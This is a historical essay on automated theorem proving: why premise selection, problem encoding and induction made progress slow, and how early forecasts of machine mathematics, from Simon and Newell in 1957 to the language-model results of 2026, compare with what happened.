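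The simplest approach is to choose theorems that share symbols with the goal, but this misses many useful ones. For example, the proof that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous uses the triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|, which does not involve continuity. A program that learns from earlier proofs can detect that theorems about continuity often depend on this inequality and suggest it for a similar goal. Such a program needs a large collection of formal proofs, which nobody had in 1960 or even 1980.

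In the 2023 results on the Mizar library, the share of theorems proved was about 15 percentage points lower when a program selected the premises than when the provers were given the ones the human authors had used. About a quarter of the theorems remained unproved even with the authors' premises, so premise selection was only part of the difficulty.

### Stating the problem

A prover can only work on what its language can express. Resolution can in principle be applied to any statement in first-order logic, but some everyday statements become extremely long when written that way. Ketland calculated that "There are at least one million books in Cambridge University library", written without numbers or sets, takes about ten million symbols, which would stretch around 10 kilometres if printed in a single line.

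Ketland also considered the pigeonhole principle for 100 people who each live in one of 99 houses. Proving in first-order logic, without numbers or sets, that two of them share a house would probably take more than 100 million symbols. The short proof depends on reasoning about numbers. So a decidable formulation of a problem can be much harder than an undecidable one, if the richer language of the undecidable one contains the concept that makes the answer obvious.

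Induction causes a related difficulty, because the statement to prove is often too weak to serve as its own induction hypothesis. One example is the claim that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square. Knowing only that the sum so far is some square does not show that adding the next odd number produces another. The stronger claim that the sum is n² works, because n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A prover has to find this stronger claim, and cut elimination does not remove the need for it, because not every lemma can be eliminated in the usual systems with an induction rule.

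People also have to write the definitions that a program uses. Hundreds of people spent years defining the ordinary concepts of mathematics in Mathlib, and no program could have proved Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis without that work. Translation between written and Lean proofs remains a source of error. Aryal reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version in October 2026 and found mismatches. For one estimate, the written proof requires four additional derivatives, but the Lean theorem it cites uses five. They did not claim that the written proof was wrong.

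### How the early problems were chosen

The first test problems were also easier than the researchers using them knew. Wang had not expected all the *Principia* theorems on quantifiers to fall within the AE fragment, and he took this as a sign of "our general ignorance" of how much of logic is decidable. He also described the 52 theorems in the Logic Theorist experiment as "among the easier ones" in the propositional chapters, although Newell, Shaw and Simon had seen no practical alternative to heuristics for proving them.

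The choice of problems helps explain why the early results looked so promising, but not why progress then took decades. Researchers moved on to textbook group theory within a few years and quickly found it much harder.

A problem can also be easy for a machine and hard for a person, or the reverse. A machine could prove Wang's theorem with 13 biconditionals by rules that would exhaust a person. Boolos's inference is obvious to a person but impossible for a first-order prover. Boolos concluded that no standard first-order system is a satisfactory model of how people recognise that one statement follows from others. If he was right, how easy a problem is for people is a poor guide to how easy it will be for a prover.

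### Weighing the explanations

The explanation that best fits the record is that proofs in the early fragments need nothing beyond what is already in the statement. Wang's propositional program only had to take a formula apart, and in the AE fragment the statement supplies the few names to substitute. The Robbins problem went beyond this, but its proof still needed only consequences of a few equations. General mathematics regularly requires something from outside the statement, such as an old theorem, a new lemma, a stronger induction hypothesis or a new concept. The restrictions that make a fragment decidable also tend to limit what a proof can require, so undecidability seems to explain more of the delay than it does.

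The language-model results of the 2020s further weaken the argument that undecidability caused the delay. Mathematics is as undecidable as it was in 1960, but programs can now prove far more of it because trained models can propose facts and intermediate claims that are likely to help.

Aryal's measurements support this explanation, with the qualification that the models, unlike resolution provers, do introduce lemmas. In a random sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library, 47% of the proofs contain an intermediate claim, compared with 17% in Mathlib. However, 40% of OpenAI's proofs are longer with these claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. OpenAI's claims also achieve only 31% of the shortening available from reusing repeated parts, while Mathlib's achieve 73%. Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, whose output no author can reorganise. Among proofs that don't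 use such tactics, the figures are 55% and 86%.

Comparison with Mathlib may be unfair because its contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them. In the two human research projects that Aryal examined, 26% of proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them. Unnecessary claims may also help a model reach a proof even if they don't shorten it, much as rough notes help a person.

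Researchers disagree about what should come next. Benzmüller and colleagues want higher-order provers to introduce new concepts in a controlled way, perhaps with help from machine learning. The companies behind the recent results have instead relied on large general models that learn from informal and formal mathematics. Knowledge of the literature, better suggestions and computing power all increased together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to their success. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, depended on earlier published work and enormous computing power.

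## Forecasts drawn from the early programs, and how they came out

On 14 November 1957, fifteen months after the Logic Theorist's first machine proof, Herbert Simon told guests at a banquet in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He had written the address with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The published version gives the date and the occasion, a meeting of operations researchers, although Beeson dates the prediction to 1956.

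Hao Wang made forecasts in 1960 based on his own programs, and others made new ones after EQP settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996. Meanwhile, critics argued that such forecasts relied on a bad inference.

### Ten years to an important theorem

Simon and Newell also expected that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion, critics would value music composed by computers, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their evidence. They mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played a fair game of checkers, and one that composed music. They described the Logic Theorist most fully. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

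In their address, Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if it can be stated explicitly and quantitatively and solved by known and feasible methods. They claimed that heuristic programs would soon solve ill-structured problems, including those for which no practical algorithm exists. The theorems in the Logic Theorist experiment are not quantitative, but a known and feasible method, the truth table, could verify all of them. The program's record was therefore weak evidence for their forecast about problems without such a method, which include most of mathematics.

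The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that it was irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell stood by their wording. In the 1960s Simon went further and predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Swarthmore College reports that for a while such forecasts made the two men something of an embarrassment to their field.

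The prediction had failed when its ten years ended in 1967. The best candidate for the theorem was SAM's lemma about lattices, which Beeson dates to 1966. But a mathematician was directing the program and recognised what the lemma was good for, so it would be generous to call it an important theorem that a computer had discovered.

### What counts as discovering an important theorem

Beeson considers the prediction fulfilled in 1996 by the Robbins proof, after "forty years, not ten". He excludes the four-colour theorem of 1976 because mathematicians had reduced the problem to cases and the computer only checked them. However, he paraphrases Simon as predicting that computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which omits "discover" and "important". SAM's lemma arguably met the deadline under Beeson's wording, but even the Robbins proof may not satisfy Simon's original.

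EQP found the proof, but Robbins had proposed the statement some sixty years earlier. In their address, Simon and Newell described the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs. If "discover" also meant finding a proof in their prediction, EQP qualifies, but "and prove" is then redundant. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, written after EQP's success, treats discovering a theorem and proving it as separate tasks, and concludes that no computer had done both for a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important.

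Programs had done each task separately. In one of Colton's examples, a program that forms mathematical theories led him to the conjecture that the number of divisors of a perfect number never divides that number. For instance, 28 is perfect because it is the sum of its smaller divisors, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14. Counting 28 itself, it has six divisors, and 6 does not divide 28. Colton used a computer to confirm the conjecture for every perfect number up to 10<sup>54</sup>, and then proved it himself.

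"Important" is just as hard to define. Colton suggests that a theorem may matter because it has applications, because it connects areas that seemed unrelated, or because its proof contains an idea that works elsewhere. The Robbins theorem, which owed its reputation mainly to the people who had failed to prove it, does poorly by these criteria because it had few known applications and its proof taught mathematicians little.

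The results of the 2020s remove the doubt about importance but not the one about discovery. Nobody disputes that the Riemann hypothesis is important, but Riemann stated it in 1859. In an intermediate case, people ask a question whose answer nobody knows, and a program determines the answer. In 2016 a program showed that 7,825 is the point at which the division of numbers in the Pythagorean triples problem becomes impossible, and in May 2026 an AI system proved the opposite of what Erdős had conjectured.

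| Reading of the 1957 prediction | First result that meets it | Years after the 1967 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A program proves something new | SAM's lemma, 1966 | None |
| A program proves a well-known conjecture | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 29 |
| A program determines and proves the answer to a well-known open question | Pythagorean triples, 2016, or the Erdős conjecture, 2026 | 49 or 59 |
| A program thinks of an important theorem by itself and proves it | No clear case by December 2026 | At least 59 |

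### Wang's expectations of 1960

In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang wrote that his approach seemed capable of leading to machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". He thought mathematicians would find machines useful for formalizing and checking outlines of proofs sooner than for proving new theorems. He expected that machines would eventually do a major portion of the work that took up research mathematicians' time.

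Wang was more guarded in public. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said in lectures in July 1960 that results had been "slight so far, but better than I expected". He repeated E. F. Moore's comparison of the search for thinking machines with alchemy. The searchers were unlikely to find what they wanted, but might discover something useful on the way, as alchemists had for chemistry. So he was optimistic about mechanical mathematics but doubted the larger claims for artificial intelligence.

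His first expectation is hard to score because it has no date. The Robbins proof came 36 years later, and few readers in 1960 would have taken "not too remote" to mean that long. A generous reader could count earlier Argonne results, some of which were difficult and new, but these also came decades after the forecast.

Wang did suggest a concrete test. The logician Ernst Specker had shown that a set theory called New Foundations becomes contradictory if one adds the axiom of choice. Wang thought that if a program could prove this unaided, the program would be worth using to look for a contradiction in New Foundations without that axiom, which it might find before any person did. But New Foundations seems to be consistent. Randall Holmes developed a proof of this, and in 2024 Sky Wilshaw finished checking it in Lean. The machine verified a person's proof, as in Wang's second expectation.

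### Formalizing known proofs, from Landau to Kepler

Wang suggested that a machine might fill the gaps in textbooks, and the first one he named was Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* (1930), which constructs the real and complex numbers from axioms for the whole numbers. L. S. van Benthem Jutting formalized Landau's book in Automath, de Bruijn's proof-checking system, and described the work in his 1977 thesis. That was 17 years after Wang's forecast and 19 years before the Robbins proof, so Wang seems to have been right about which would come first.

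But Automath only checked proofs, so Jutting had to fill the gaps himself, which Wang had intended the machine to do. Wang's experience had already suggested how laborious this could be. The Harvard Crimson reports that he spent seven hours coding 376 theorems from *Principia*, which the computer then proved in nine minutes. Those theorems were already in logical symbols, whereas most of Landau's arguments were in words.

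Formalization did not immediately become useful to working mathematicians either. They could check most proofs well enough by reading them, and writing a formal version took far longer. Formalization was more attractive for proofs that referees could not check in full.

Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Heawood found a flaw in it, and the 1976 proof depended on a computer. In December 2004 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research announced that he had verified the theorem with a proof assistant. The journal Science described such programs as "no longer toys" and reported that Jeremy Avigad had used one to verify the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are.

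The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computations. The referees could not certify all of it, so Hales began a project to formalize the proof, which a large team completed in 2014. Wang had this kind of use in mind, a machine check of a new mathematical result, but it came 54 years after his paper.

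The proof assistants helped with calculations and routine steps, but people still wrote most of the formal proofs. Hammers came closer to Wang's aim in the 2010s, and by 2026 a language model could formalize OpenAI's long Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day.

Wang correctly predicted that machines would be useful for checking known proofs before they were much use for finding new ones, but they took longer than he expected to write formal versions of those proofs themselves. They became able to do so within a few years of being able to prove famous open conjectures across mathematics.

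### Forecasts after the Robbins proof

The most accurate forecast was also the narrowest. In September 1996, William McCune told his colleague Larry Wos that he thought they could solve the Robbins problem, according to Obermiller's (1997) profile in The University of Chicago Magazine. EQP found the proof the following month. McCune was amazed, but he had had good reason to hope. In February, EQP had proved that Winker's weaker condition was enough, and deriving that condition from the Robbins equation was a problem of the same kind.

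Wos thought reasoning programs would become loyal assistants that did mathematicians' routine work, "and sometimes much more". Hammers and language models eventually took on this role. He also conjectured that people might soon carry "thought processors" that used automated reasoning to prevent slips such as scheduling two meetings at once. Electronic calendars can now warn of such clashes, but they only need to compare times.

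Wos's boldest claim was that automated reasoning would deliver far more than artificial intelligence, and fairly soon, because it did not try to emulate the human mind. This was wrong even within mathematics, where by 2026 language models trained largely on human writing could prove theorems far outside the range of Wos's provers. But Wos was right to value exact reasoning, since the most reliable of these results depend on a proof checker.

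In the late 1970s, Irving Kaplansky, who had taught Wos, predicted that automated reasoning would let twenty-first-century mathematicians tackle problems so sophisticated that a mathematician of his own time would find the work incomprehensible. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this prediction only in part, because the problem was old and mathematicians in 2026 could not at first follow the proof either.

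Wos admitted that other mathematicians had reacted defensively to the Robbins proof. Obermiller quotes him explaining that people "don't want to feel like they're becoming obsolete", but their doubts could still be justified. Some years later, Beeson counted fewer than 100 theorems first proved by a computer. He wrote that a 500-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent", and this forecast held for more than twenty years.

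### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized the optimism about artificial intelligence for what he called the first-step fallacy. A researcher gets a machine to do a little of what people can do and describes this as the first step towards the whole, which assumes that further steps of the same kind lead to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was still making this argument in 2012. He wrote that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on, because a serious obstacle may lie ahead.

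Dreyfus had begun his criticism in 1965 with a RAND report titled *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Wang had repeated the same comparison five years earlier. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus grouped theorems that have a mechanical proof procedure with simple games such as noughts and crosses, and the rest with chess, among activities that are formal in principle but intractable in practice. The *Principia* theorems all came from decidable fragments, so on this view success with them gave no reason to expect success with the rest of mathematics.

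Seymour Papert of MIT replied in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He ridiculed Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right, and in the 1980s Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories built a robot that played the game. Dreyfus had judged future machines by the limits of existing ones, an inference as weak as the one he criticised.

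A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence, but questioned how much this mattered. Researchers can be overconfident about a project that will eventually succeed, and a conclusion can be true even if it does not follow from the evidence.

The Logic Theorist showed that a machine could search for a proof. This made later success somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on whether the remaining problems resemble the solved ones. Bar-Hillel's argument refutes the claim that later success must follow from early success, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that early success makes later success more likely.

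The sceptics' own predictions had mixed results. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, Dreyfus recommended in 1965 that researchers aim for a human-computer symbiosis in which computers process symbols in formally structured domains. This was good advice for theorem proving for about fifty years. SAM, Boyer and Moore's program, EQP and the proof assistants all depended on a person to supply what the program lacked.

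Dreyfus's claim that theorems without a mechanical procedure were intractable held up less well. In 1996 EQP proved one, the Robbins conjecture, by the kind of restricted search that he thought would not get far, although for mathematics as a whole the difficulty lasted much longer. In 2012 he wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards artificial intelligence, or that it was even possible. He meant general intelligence, and proving theorems is not enough to settle that question. But it is hard to deny that programs that can take a problem in ordinary language and prove a new result about it are a sign of progress. Dreyfus could fairly reply that these programs learned from examples and did not follow the hand-written rules he had attacked.

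### The forecasts compared

The last column gives the delay for optimistic forecasts and, for sceptical ones, how long the claim held.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Evidence then available | Outcome | Delay or duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Important new theorem within ten years | 38 of 52 easy *Principia* theorems | Missed; Robbins proof in 1996 on a lenient reading | 29 years past the deadline |
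| Wang, 1960 | Difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future" | Over 350 *Principia* theorems in 8.4 minutes | Robbins proof in 1996 | 36 years; no deadline given |
| Wang, 1960 | Formalizing useful sooner than finding new theorems | The same | Right for checking; people wrote the formal proofs | 17 years to Landau, 54 to Kepler |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Human–computer symbiosis is the realistic aim | Programs limited to simple formal problems | Right until programs needed much less help | About 50 years |
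| Dreyfus, 1972 | Theorems without a mechanical procedure are intractable in practice | Search growth in early programs | Refuted for one hard problem in 1996, and more widely in the 2020s | 24 to about 50 years |
| Kaplansky, late 1970s | Work beyond the understanding of mathematicians of his day | Argonne's early provers | Partly met by the Riemann proof of 2026 | Nearly 50 years; the claim was about the 21st century |
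| McCune, September 1996 | EQP can solve the Robbins problem | EQP's proof of Winker's lemma | Right | About a month |
| Wos, 1997 | Provers will be assistants to mathematicians | The Robbins proof | Right | About 15 years to effective hammers |
| Wos, 1997 | Automated reasoning will deliver more than artificial intelligence | The Robbins proof | Wrong by the 2020s | Not applicable |
| Beeson, early 2000s | 500-page computer proof of a famous question is not imminent | Fewer than 100 first proofs by computer | Right for the near future | Over 20 years |

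### Checks on extrapolation

Forecasters could have checked whether their test problems resembled the problems in their forecasts. Simon and Newell predicted important new mathematics on the basis of theorems with at most three letters. Wang had a larger sample and also tried examples from logic textbooks, which showed him that his method for decidable formulas was of limited use. McCune's earlier problem closely resembled the Robbins problem, and his forecast came true within weeks. SAT solvers also pass this check, because developers test them on many of the same kinds of industrial problem that users want to solve.

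A method's guarantee supports a forecast only if it includes a practical limit on the time needed. Wang's propositional procedure had a guarantee that justified confidence about theorems of the size found in *Principia*. Resolution has a guarantee too, but it still failed on many textbook exercises. EQP solved the Robbins problem with settings that gave up completeness.

The growth in running time was a better warning. Newell, Shaw and Simon already knew that running times rose sharply with each extra step in a proof. Most of the Logic Theorist's proofs had only one or two steps, and an important theorem would probably need many more. This was good reason to doubt that the Logic Theorist or a faster version of it would find one, but it did not rule out that a different kind of program could.

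Chess shows why this check shouldn't be relied on alone. The number of possible games also grows exponentially with the number of moves, but a computer only had to look far enough ahead to beat its opponent. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and Conversable Economist stresses how much computing power had grown by then. Faster machines helped theorem provers much less, because a proof needs every step.

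In scoring a forecast, it matters whether the later success came from the same method, though this can be judged only afterwards. EQP developed out of resolution and paramodulation, so the Robbins proof gives little support to the reasoning behind the 1957 prediction. Language models are closer to Simon and Newell's idea of a heuristic, because they suggest promising steps without guaranteeing that they will work. But they learn from millions of examples, whereas programmers wrote the Logic Theorist's four methods by hand, so the general idea lasted better than the program Simon offered as evidence for it.

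### Limits of scoring in hindsight

These checks fit the cases partly because they were drawn from those cases. A fair test would apply them in advance to other fields, including some where early success continued smoothly. The cases are also few and not independent, since Simon, Newell and Wang all based their forecasts on theorems from the same book.

Famous forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed more readily than cautious ones that came true. None of the forecasters gave a probability, so we cannot tell whether Simon thought the theorem he predicted was nearly certain or only somewhat more likely than not. Some of the latest outcomes may also change, because mathematicians were still reviewing the 2026 results in December of that year.

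In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions about artificial intelligence, including Dreyfus's. They found that experts were generally overconfident and argued that all kinds of prediction should allow for more uncertainty. That applies to pessimists as well. Conversable Economist pointed out in 2020 that excessive optimism in 1957 does not prove that similar optimism later is unfounded.
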